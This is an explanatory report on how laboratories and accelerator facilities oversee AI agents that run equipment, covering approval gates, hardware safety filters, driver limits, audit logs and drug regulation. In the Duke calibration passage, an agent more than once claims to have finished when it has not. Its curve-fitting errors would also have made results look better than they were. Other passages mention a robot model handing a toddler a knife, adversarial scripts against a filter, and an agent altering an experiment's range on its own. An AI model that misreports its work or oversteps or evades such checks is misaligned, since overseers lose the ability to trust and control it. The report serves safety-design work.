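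*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of Osprey at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam there typically causes at least 30 minutes of downtime. In a single message, a user asked the agent to test the accelerator's adjustable magnets. The agent looked up the range of recent magnet gaps, wrote a script to move each magnet through 30 settings and back while measuring the beam, and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurement took about an hour. An operator had to approve anything that would write to the control system.

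Whoever approved that script approved roughly 60 settings per magnet at once and could have worked out every one beforehand. The Toronto researcher knew only that the agent would choose from 28 wells. Plan approval therefore gives the reviewer more certainty, but it suits work whose steps don't depend on the results. According to Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture*, a plan is fixed once the system has created it. For investigations where each result affects the next step, the documentation recommends a mode in which the agent decides one step at a time and any approval is also step by step. Campaign limits suit this kind of work because they restrict what the agent can do but leave the order open.

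Osprey has since replaced its own planner with a general coding agent, currently Claude Code, according to *Status of Osprey*, a paper by Hellert, Martino and colleagues for a May 2026 accelerator conference. An operator approves, modifies or rejects each proposed action that touches the machine, and software then checks the action against a list of permitted channels and their limits. Seven accelerator facilities of the US Department of Energy have deployed the framework.

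The paper's main reason for the change is that a small team can't keep pace with commercial coding agents. It doesn't report that plan approval failed, though supporters of action-by-action approval could still count the change in their favour. A single action can also be very large. At LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, the agent assembled and deployed an optimisation routine using variables, ranges and objectives from earlier runs. The routine substantially improved the laser's pulse intensity. An operator who approves a routine like that is approving a set of limits, even if the software presents it as one action.

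### Deciding in advance what counts as a departure

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to decide beforehand when the agent must check with a person. Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford who develops AI for laboratories, proposed a default in an interview with the biotechnology magazine GEN. He would add this sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." People would set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while the agent carried out routine work. Cong compares this to a self-driving car, whose passenger chooses the destination but doesn't need to drive.

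Cong's rule sends any action that isn't in the protocol to a person, so nobody has to foresee every bad action. A list of forbidden actions will always miss some. For instance, Cong's rule would have required the Carnegie Mellon agent to ask before it lowered the top concentration in its repeat experiment.

Few protocols specify what to do about small problems such as a bubble, a late plate or a slightly odd reading. If the agent reads the rule strictly, it will ask about all of these, and the scientist will be back to approving individual steps. If it reads the rule loosely, it will decide for itself what the protocol covers. At Genentech, a protocol that permitted retries would have let Claude try again in the foamy well. Cong's sentence is also only an instruction to the model, so it works only if the agent recognises a departure from the protocol and obeys. Cong himself warns that AI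 systems sometimes exceed their parameters.

Software can enforce a rule more reliably if somebody can express it as a list or a number. In the simulated Toronto campaigns, for example, every well contained the same amount of a reference substance, so an unusually weak signal from it suggested a failed injection or transfer. Under the instructions, the agent had to treat an injection as invalid if this signal fell below 340,000, and retry the well once. If the retry also failed, the agent had to report the well as unmeasurable and exclude it. This rule leaves very little to interpretation, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew what this kind of failure looked like, and it would have missed a contaminated well with a strong reference signal.

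A laboratory can also call people in when progress slows. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built software that monitors a self-driving laboratory called Polybot. When performance declines, the software prompts researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or refine the range of designs. UChicago PME's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* reports that the resulting electronic material performed 150 percent better than materials made with the previous leading technique, but that comparison doesn't isolate how much the human decisions contributed. This kind of trigger is also better at catching a stalled search than a false success, because a measurement error that makes the results look better wouldn't register as a decline.

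Even for ordinary computer files, developers have had to adjust what agents may do without approval after trying them out. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that manage scientific computing workflows, and two refinements the developers made while using the system. The agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agents' own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

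## The case for checks enforced by software and hardware

Engineers who would rely mainly on automatic checks and interlocks want protection that still works when a reviewer misreads a request or the agent misreads a rule in its instructions. A program that compares a requested laser power with a maximum works the same way at 4 a.m. as at noon, and it runs before the device acts. People then review only the requests that the rules can't settle, which should be few enough for someone to read each one properly.

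Some processes are also too fast for anyone to supervise. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses a burst of electric current to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Nobody could reach a stop button in that time, so the safeguard that limits the current has to be in place before the run starts.

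Relying on the agent's own good behaviour also looks risky. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports how five Claude models handled six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the failure rates don't represent everyday use, and none of the scenarios was set in a laboratory. But the results suggest that a model's good conduct in a chat window is weak evidence of how safely it will run a machine.

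Refusals are unreliable as well. In RoboHarm, a benchmark from September 2026, researchers repeatedly asked three AI systems to do five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty came from one model refusing one task, and all other combinations of model and task produced a total of two.

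### How the trapped-ion filter handles a request

The most detailed working example of an automatic check comes from a physics experiment at Duke University, with a second installation at the University of Maryland. A trapped-ion experiment uses electric fields to hold single charged atoms in a vacuum, and lasers to cool them, change their state and read it out. The control software, ARTIQ, times these operations to the nanosecond. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own ARTIQ programs instead of choosing from a library of finished routines, but permission to write a program does not include authority to run it.

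The agent can communicate only with a program, the safety filter. No tool call gets past the filter without an authorisation token, which permits one call with exactly the contents the filter checked. If the agent changes a single number, the token no longer matches the call. Running the call uses up the token, so the agent can't save it for later or use it twice. The design is meant for an agent that makes mistakes or picks up misleading text from a log file, and it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

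Suppose the operator has capped the signal that controls a laser's brightness at 60 percent of full strength. The agent wants to find the frequency at which an ion responds, and submits a script that steps through 41 frequencies at 50 percent. The request then goes through four stages:

1. The filter scans the text of the script for forbidden commands, such as those that would give it access to the host computer.
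2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the real devices, and lists every hardware operation the script would perform.
3. The filter compares each operation with the operator's limits for that particular device. These cover frequencies, signal strengths, phases, voltages and on-off pulses.
4. Since all the values are within bounds, the filter issues a token and forwards the call. ARTIQ runs the script on the real hardware, and the data and logs go back to the agent.

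Suppose the ion's response is weak, and the agent raises the signal to 80 percent. The script has changed, so it needs a new token. The simulator lists a setting of 80, and the filter compares this with the cap of 60 and blocks the call before the laser receives anything. The agent can revise the script and submit it again.

If the revised script also opened a shutter that the operator had never listed, the filter would have no limits to check the call against, so it would block the call and pass it to a person. That person could add the shutter to the list with suitable limits or issue a token for that one call. The filter also blocks calls and passes them to a person if the simulator is offline.

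Running the script in simulation can expose problems that are easy to miss when reading it. For example, a loop may raise a voltage by a small step on each pass, while every line of the code looks harmless. The simulator's list shows the final voltage, which a reviewer would otherwise have to work out by hand.

### What people still decide

Some requests always need a person's approval. Turning off the trap's radio-frequency field is one example, because it releases all the ions and the operator then has to reload the trap. Calls to instruments that the simulator doesn't cover also need a token from a person. The token can allow repeated use and stays valid across sessions until somebody revokes it, so whoever issues it has to consider later calls as well as the first.

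The team withheld two pieces of equipment from the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The valve appears in the simulator's list, so the filter can detect and reject any script that operates it. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, which runs from a separate power supply that the agent has no connection to. The oven's arrangement is safer, because a fault in the filter could give the agent access to the valve but not to the oven.

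Staff would look for ways around a filter that often blocked legitimate work. This one passed all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. If those scripts are typical of later work, the true rate of false refusals is probably below half a percent, though only a long period of normal use would confirm that. When Wang and colleagues attacked the filter with adversarial scripts, it blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit. But they found gaps that they still have to close before it could resist a determined attacker.

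### Three limits of the filter

To save time, the filter stores an approval for each script that passes the simulation and skips that stage if the agent resubmits an identical one. These approvals don't expire. If the operator lowered the cap from 60 to 40 percent, the original script at 50 percent could still run until somebody cancelled its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues decided against rerunning the simulation for every approved script after each change because it would be too slow during routine tuning.

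This weakness is awkward because an operator is most likely to tighten a limit just after learning that the old one was dangerous. It also brings back the reliance on human memory that automatic checks are supposed to remove. A possible remedy is to save the simulator's list of operations for each script and check it against the new limits, without running the simulation again.

A second limit is that the simulator can't fully check scripts that react to a measurement. It can't predict how the real ion will behave, so its light detector always reads zero, as if the ion were dark. If a script applied a correcting pulse only when the ion was bright, the simulation would never reach that pulse. Checking every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no measurements in a row allow more than a million paths. The filter is therefore reliable only for scripts whose operations are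 fixed in advance, and it rejects the conditional ones it detects. Ordinary calibration isn't affected, but the agent can't safely write experiments that have to respond to an ion within nanoseconds, which rules out some useful science.

The filter also doesn't check whether an experiment is sensible, so a script can stay within every bound and still measure nothing of interest. Wang and colleagues limited the filter this way because a narrow guarantee is easier to verify. They expect the agent to discover scientific mistakes as it compares its results and revises its scripts, but their magnetic-field experiment gives some reason to doubt that it always will.

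### Where the agent got stuck

The agent began with five stages of calibration, from basic laser cooling to measuring how long the ion keeps its quantum state. It needed advice on only one, cooling the ions' motion, where the operator told it to take more data and apply a stricter test of fit. The operator later asked for a faster procedure, and the agent rewrote the cooling sequence, cutting it from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

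The agent's next task was to cancel the magnetic noise that 60-hertz mains electricity creates around the trap. It measured the noise, calculated an opposing waveform and sent it to a coil through a separate waveform generator. Adjusting the waveform's overall strength and timing helped a great deal at first, but the agent kept adjusting the same two values after the improvement levelled off. The noise contains several frequencies, and the coil and its amplifier shift each by a different amount, so each frequency needed its own correction.

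The operator had to redirect the agent towards this solution, chose a better measure of success, and noticed errors in the curve fitting that would have made the result look better than it was. More than once, the agent declared that it had finished when it hadn't. With the operator's help, the agent got the ion to keep its quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas without the correction the signal had collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds.

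Wang and colleagues later gave the same model the same problems as separate questions in new conversations, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the necessary physics knowledge but couldn't detect when its approach had stopped working, though they caution that this rests on one campaign. They suggest having software detect a poor fit and prompt the agent to re-examine its method, or having a second agent detect when the first is stuck. Neither has been tested yet.

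This gives some support to automatic checks, because the operator spent time on the physics and left the voltages to the filter. But nothing in the filter alerted the operator to step in. The filter allows a waveform whether it cancels the noise well or badly, so somebody had to be following the results without an alarm.

### Limits inside the device driver

The filter at Duke relies on a simulator for one family of control software. Wang and colleagues write that other systems would need simulators of similar quality, and for most laboratory instruments nobody has built one. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, puts the limits in the driver, the software that translates between a computer and a machine. This approach is simpler and could work with any programmable device.

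Each driver offers the same basic commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The owner adds facts that would otherwise be in a paper manual or a technician's head, such as the weight of a robot arm. The owner can write these facts in ordinary language or be interviewed by an agent. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

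A limit might restrict a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives an example from Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus, where the standard originated. Her microscope shines a laser on living zebrafish, and a limit in its driver stops an agent from accidentally using enough power to bleach the sample. An agent also controlled QuEra's lasers through the standard, and the company says the limits work independently of the model.

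That independence separates an enforced limit from an instruction to the agent. Outsiders can't yet examine how well the standard achieves it. At the end of August, noze found that Anthropic had not published the specification, a written security model or tests that a driver must pass. It therefore isn't clear how a sentence in ordinary language becomes an enforced numerical limit, or what happens if the owner gets the number wrong.

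### Six faults and a second plate at Carnegie Mellon

The best public evidence on the standard's safety comes from a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there automated a dose-response experiment, which measures how strongly a substance acts at a series of concentrations. A liquid handler makes each concentration by diluting the one before, a robotic arm carries the plate, a plate reader measures the wells, and cameras monitor the equipment.

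The devices ran on three computers with incompatible software. The arm read its instructions from job files in a folder, and the plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver had to control it through its on-screen windows. Even so, writing the drivers and connecting everything took about eight hours, compared with the several weeks a supplier usually needs. The finished system ran experiments about three times faster than before.

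Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a plate turned the wrong way round
- a plate reader that was already busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that didn't respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. This is what an automatic check should do, and a tired person could easily have missed the rotated plate. noze rightly calls six tests a small sample. Repeating them would add little, because a fixed rule will usually give the same answer each time. Testing other kinds of fault would be more informative. The system could detect all six before it started, so the tests don't show whether it would catch a plate that slips halfway through a run, or a valid command with a wrong volume in it.

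After these tests, the agent ran the dye experiment in which it discarded a plate and halved the top concentration without human input. The readings had stopped rising at high concentrations, and the first curve had an R² below 0.9, meaning it accounted for less than 90 percent of the variation in the data.

The agent didn't exceed its authority, because the researchers had designed the workflow for it to assess the curve and adjust the range. However, *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that the published account doesn't explain how the boundaries of that authority were set, such as how many plates the agent could use or when it had to consult a person. The device limits were irrelevant, since every movement in the second run was as safe as in the first.

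With a real drug, the change could have affected the findings. Readings that level off at high doses may mean the detector has reached its maximum, in which case a lower dose range is the right correction. They may also mean the drug has reached its full effect, which the experiment is often meant to measure. Cutting off the top of the range would then produce a neater curve from less informative data, and that curve would pass a rule that accepts any R² above 0.9.

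Defenders of automatic checks can answer that a laboratory can write rules about experiments as well as equipment. The driver could allow one plate per run and lock the concentration range, much as the checks in Toronto enforced a list of wells and a set number of injections. These rules would have stopped the Carnegie Mellon agent and brought in a researcher. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand and know which changes would affect the result.

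### Checking the whole experiment

A schema for describing experiments can catch some errors that a limit on a single command would miss. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents write a structured description of each experiment, stating what to mix and what to measure. Other software would then check the description against what the equipment can do and the current state of the laboratory, translate it into device commands, and check again as the experiment runs.

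Confused units are one mistake this could prevent. Yang and colleagues point out that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute, while others take the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity. On a rotor with a radius of 10 centimetres, 15,000 revolutions per minute produces about 25,000 times gravity. If the machine treated "15,000" as the force instead, it would turn at only about 11,600 revolutions per minute. Both speeds could be within the machine's limits, so a maximum wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a schema that requires a unit would.

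Yang and colleagues used their approach to run one experiment from start to finish in an automated laboratory at the University of Michigan, measuring how well a battery material conducts ions. This shows that the method can operate real equipment, but they don't report how many faulty experiments it would catch. Much of the wider system, including the ability to move experiments between laboratories, is still a proposal.

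A correct format also doesn't guarantee a correct experiment. A schema may accept a protocol in which the robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the DNA-free control. A specific rule against reusing tips would catch this, but people often learn which rules they need only after a mistake, as Ginkgo's staff did when GPT-5 overfilled wells.

### Predicting what the material will do

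*Safe-SDL* goes further and proposes that software predict the physical result of a command. The proposal addresses what Zhang and colleagues call the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", in which an agent writes a valid command that is dangerous to carry out. Before each operation, their system would reserve the equipment, record its present state, simulate the whole change and test the result against safety limits. Afterwards, it would confirm that the equipment had reached the intended state.

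During the operation, a controller would adjust commands that come too close to a limit. It would use a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For a furnace with a limit of 900 °C, h could be 900 − T, where T is the temperature. The controller then allows a heating rate of at most γ × h, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the furnace can heat by 20 °C per minute at 700 °C, but by only 1 °C per minute at 890 °C. The furnace never exceeds the limit, provided that the thermometer is accurate and the heater responds as expected.

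If the agent requests a heating rate of 30 °C per minute at 700 °C, the controller applies 20 °C per minute, the nearest safe value, instead of refusing. This keeps the experiment going, but heating a material more slowly may change its structure. The agent has to receive the actual rate, or it will attribute the result to the rate it requested.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the approach with an agent that tried to add a catalyst to a reaction all at once. A simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command, and the agent planned instead to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. They support the framework with such descriptions of other groups' systems and with benchmarks in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. They didn't build the complete framework and measure how often it prevents an accident.

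Its simulations would also be much harder to get right than those of the trapped-ion simulator at Duke, which only has to list the settings that a script would send to the hardware. A chemistry simulator has to predict how much heat a mixture will release, and for a new reaction that may be unknown. Zhang and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions until experiments provide better data, which would make the check strictest for the most original work.

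### Letting a model judge what rules can't describe

Some hazards are easy to see but hard to express as a number, such as an open bottle in a robot arm's path. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) has a separate AI model review each task, action and irreversible operation using images of the scene. In tests with six leading models, in simulation and on physical robots, the system reduced harm with all six, added little delay and largely preserved their ability to finish tasks.

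A judge of this kind can notice things that no one thought to write a rule about, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. The filter at Duke always returns the same result for the same script and limits because it doesn't use a language model to decide. The choice may also have legal consequences in Europe, where the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web.

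A laboratory could use both fixed limits and a language model, and Wang and colleagues mention a model that flags hazards beyond numerical limits as a possible addition to their filter. If the model can only add refusals, its mistakes will cause delays and may bring a person in unnecessarily, but they can't let through a command that the fixed limits forbid. If it can also overrule those limits, the equipment's safety depends on the model's judgment.

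## The case for complete records and named responsibility

Approval gates, campaign limits and automatic checks are meant to stop bad actions before they happen, but all three have let some through. Two faulty plates passed Ginkgo's schema, and an injection limit in Toronto changed without a second approval. Drug regulators expect such failures to continue, as do researchers who study provenance, the record that traces a result back to the data, code, decisions and people that produced it. They argue that a laboratory must be able to show afterwards who authorised what, find the error and correct every result it affected.

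In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker whose AI tool rated manufacturing incidents by risk. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Then a periodic review sorted several months of ratings by site and found that one site had nothing above medium. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this one did packaging. Because the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the packaging site's incidents too low, including some that should have been high risk.

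A reviewer who knew packaging well might have caught a few of these errors, but the pattern was visible only across the stored ratings. Bhandari doesn't report how many ratings were wrong, so the case shows that this kind of error exists but not how common it is.

Records also help staff trace how far an error has spread. Suppose a laboratory learns that one lot of a reagent was contaminated. If its records link each result to a reagent lot, staff can list the affected results in minutes and keep the others. Without those links, they have to distrust every result since the lot arrived. An approval gate can't identify the affected results, however high its catch rate. The case for records is strongest where the harm would come from somebody relying on a wrong result, and weakest for the irreversible losses that worry supporters of action-by-action approval.

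### What one entry should hold

A single command may result from decisions by the scientist who started the agent, the person who approved its limits, and the model that chose the action. Its log entry has to identify all of them. In Toronto, the software attributed each record to both the agent and the owner of the chat room. Liu and colleagues also kept the inputs and result of every tool call, and users can export the whole sequence to compare it with a later run.

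The model's version matters because laboratories change models mid-project. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe an agent that wrote recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. They switched the agent from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 after its first run on the real machine, and amended its instructions seven times, logging what prompted each change. Anyone comparing an early mirror with a late one needs these records to distinguish the effect of a better model from that of better instructions.

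The entry below is invented, but it contains a fault that Penkov and colleagues found in their control software. The software accepted one form of command, discarded it and logged nothing, so a power supply stayed off while the caller believed it was on.

| Field | Entry 1,204 |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Requested by | Agent "mirror-2", started by Dr Rahman |
| Model and instructions | Claude Fable 5.1; instructions, version 8 |
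| Request | Switch on power supply 2 (ruthenium) at 100 watts |
| Agent's stated reason | Start of first ruthenium layer |
| Limits in force | Version 3: at most 150 watts on supply 2 |
| Limits approved by | Dr Chen, 13 October 2026, 16:20 UTC |
| Automatic checks | Power within limit; vacuum ready |
| Reply from control software | Request accepted, 10:32:07 |
| Device state, read separately | Output off, 0 watts, 10:32:12 |
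| Later changes | None at time of writing; corrections follow as new entries |
| Fingerprint of entry 1,203 | 9f3c…a71e |

Without the line for the device's state, this would look like a successful step. When Dr Rahman finds the problem, entry 1,204 stays as it was, and the correction goes into a new entry that refers to it, excludes the mirror from the results and gives the reason.

### Why a transcript isn't enough

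A saved conversation with an agent contains the prompts, the model's answers and usually the tool calls with their replies. It helps a reader understand why the agent did something, but it can be wrong about what the instrument did.

Penkov and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Their control software replies as soon as it accepts a request, and if an interlock then blocks the action, only the machine's event log shows it. If the connection drops, the agent can't tell from the missing reply whether the command ran. An abort command returns at once, although the machine needs about 30 seconds to shut down. Old alarms stay on the active list until an operator resets it. Penkov and colleagues recommend a second call after each command to read the machine's state, which would supply the 0 watts in the sample entry. A transcript will also miss anything a person does at the instrument's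 own controls.

A log that the agent writes about itself is weaker still. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reproduces an instruction telling its agents to record their completed work, decisions and changed files after each session, and never to delete or overwrite earlier logs. Such a log is reliable only if the agent obeys and describes its work accurately. In the mirror experiment, the agent could write only to its own project in the laboratory notebook, and people entered every measurement used to score it, so it couldn't pick or alter its own results. Penkov and colleagues add that nobody has deliberately tried to break that boundary.

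People's records have gaps too. Penkov and colleagues examined the laboratory's older archive and found that none of the fitted results had a link to the file it came from, and that one file was attached to the wrong sample. The sample tagged as the best had no script or run log, and the only record of its recipe was a note that it repeated an earlier run.

Software can avoid some of these gaps by saving the agent's requests and the instrument's data together. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for X-ray experiments that writes the full record of tool calls to the logbook with the measurement run's identifier, so a reader can later match the calls to the run. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that instruments also report evidence that software can check, because silent failures such as contamination and sample mix-ups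 can ruin a sound plan. For example, a balance under the plate could confirm that a dispenser had added roughly the right amount of liquid.

### Storage that only adds

In append-only storage, users and software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. For the Toronto injection limit, a database that keeps only the current value would contain "30", and a reviewer would assume somebody had approved 30. An append-only log would contain the approval of 20, followed by a separate entry for the change to 30, with a name and a time.

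In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) make recommendations for scientific agents at facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source, where they work. Software would calculate a project's current state from a log of events, so the latest dashboard never replaces the history. The log would include pauses, approvals, rejected candidates and safety stops. Without this record, a failed replication can disappear, or a later automated step can overwrite a scientist's correction without anyone noticing.

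A common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries together. The software runs each entry through a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. Each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the laboratory should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the administrator's control. If anyone later rewrote an entry it covers, the log would no longer match the fingerprint that was sent.

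*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a working prototype of a tamper-evident log for the training, deployment and monitoring of language models. Its designers report that developers can add it to existing software with modest effort, so the work involved is a fairly weak reason not to keep such a log.

Secure storage doesn't correct false entries or recover events that were never recorded. Comparing two independent logs can help reveal missing events. In the mirror laboratory, the agent's log would have contained a request to switch on the power supply, but the machine's log would have had no matching event.

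### Following a result back to its causes

A chronological log shows the order of events, but a reviewer usually starts from a strange result and wants to know what led to it. W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes how a result came about as a graph with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a sample or a data file. An activity is something that happens, such as a measurement. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity, so the term is broader than "AI agent". Standard links join the items. For example, a measurement "used" a sample, and a data file "was generated by" the measurement.

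For GPT-5's failed plate at Ginkgo, the graph would link the zero yields back to the plate reading, the dispensing run, the file of volumes and finally the code that mixed up nanolitres and microlitres. Following the links forward from that code would then identify any other plates affected by the same mistake.

The basic PROV standard has no special classes for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as one type of PROV agent and each use of a tool as an activity. If the tool consulted a language model, the graph links the activity to that consultation, and links the consultation to the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code to capture its inputs and outputs, and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompts and responses.

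Souza and colleagues designed an example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next one, software scores the options, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so an early mistake can spread through a part with thousands of layers. A user can use the graph to retrieve the options and the model's explanation for layer 2, trace a bad choice back to the sensor data, and find every later layer it influenced.

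The evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the printing process. Souza and colleagues also didn't plant errors to test how many a user would find. Their queries about errors begin after somebody has identified a faulty decision, so the graph speeds up an investigation but doesn't detect the error that prompts it. The saved explanation may not describe the real cause of the model's choice, but the recorded inputs and choice are reliable if the software captured them correctly.

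Yin and colleagues would extend the chain to the sentences in a scientific report. In their example, an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log contains a smaller gain. The prompt and tool calls may all be on file, but a reviewer would have to search hundreds of them to find the mismatch. They propose storing the claim as a separate record, linked to the exact value offered as evidence for it. A person or a program compares the two and adds a verdict, such as "unsupported". If new evidence later contradicts the claim, the old verdict stays in the log beside the new one.

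Yin and colleagues suggest linking a claim of novelty to the sample, its X-ray pattern, the database entry used for comparison and the threshold for counting as new. In the dispute over whether the A-Lab's materials were new, such a record would have let outside chemists challenge the threshold directly. The approach is still a proposal, however, and a wrong threshold would still produce a false claim, even if it were well documented. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a study at Brookhaven National Laboratory, also treats attribution as more important as agents take on more of an experiment, and cites Yin-style links between claims and logs as an emerging part of automated research.

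### Part 11 and Annex 11

Drug makers have had legal duties of this kind for decades. The main US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997, text as of August 2026). It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete a record. Changes must not obscure the earlier information, and the organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

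Each signed record must include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. A signature belongs to one individual and nobody else may use it, so an agent that signed with a scientist's password would break the rule. Organisations also need written policies that hold people responsible for whatever they initiate under their signatures.

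Part 11 covers electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require, and those that organisations submit to the agency under the main US drug and public health laws. It applies to a company that tests medicines before release, but not to a university group exploring a new reaction. The type of experiment doesn't determine whether Part 11 applies. For example, the protein assay that Claude automated at Genentech would come under it if the company used the result to release a batch of medicine.

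Part 11, which dates from 1997, refers to the actions of "operators" without indicating whether software can be one, and it doesn't mention model versions or prompts. A laboratory could meet its audit trail requirements and still be unable to reconstruct why an agent chose a setting. The rule also doesn't expressly require a reason for each change or regular review of the audit trail.

Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, covers both complete records and named responsibility for computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, a manufacturer uses a risk assessment to decide whether a system should have an audit trail, an automatic record of changes and deletions that matter for quality. The manufacturer should document the reason for each change or deletion and review the audit trail regularly.

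In 2025, regulators consulted on a replacement for the 2011 text of EU GMP Annex 11. The draft is 19 pages long, compared with five for the current text, according to the consultant Danilo Maruccia in *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. The software company Scilife notes that the 2011 text applies until a revision takes effect.

### Annex 22 and language models

The draft *Annex 22* would be the first part of the EU guide to deal specifically with AI. It comes from the European regulators and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft would keep language models out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For those uses, it would accept only models that always give the same output for the same input and don't learn during use.

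Under the draft, a manufacturer could use a language model for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that its output was suitable. Where a model advises a person who makes the decision, and the manufacturer relies on that person and does less testing of the model, the manufacturer should define the person's responsibility, monitor their performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. For a critical process, this might mean checking every output.

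The ban on critical uses counts against the view that good records are enough. Drug regulators have more experience with audit trails than almost anyone, yet their draft would forbid an agent to make a critical decision about a medicine, however complete its log.

They may soften this. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari, and many respondents supported allowing generative AI in some form. In May 2026, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group was considering whether to judge a model by its impact on quality and patients, and by how well a manufacturer can reduce the risks, instead of by its type.

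EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Its programme, *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, included the question of whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight is enough. The answer could determine whether a drug maker may ever let a language model agent adjust a production process.

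Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari wrote on 4 November, so its ban isn't yet in force. The inspectors' work plan set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for a final text, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries, but two of its main oversight provisions cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and major modifications and monitor how it works in use. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias,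 the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

Few research laboratories will have to follow Article 12 or Article 14. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university builds to run its own spectrometer would normally be exempt. A commercial agent for both laboratories and factories might not be, because research isn't its only purpose. Even then, the two articles would apply only if the system counted as high-risk. Running laboratory equipment isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent would be more likely to count as high-risk by being a safety component in certain regulated products.

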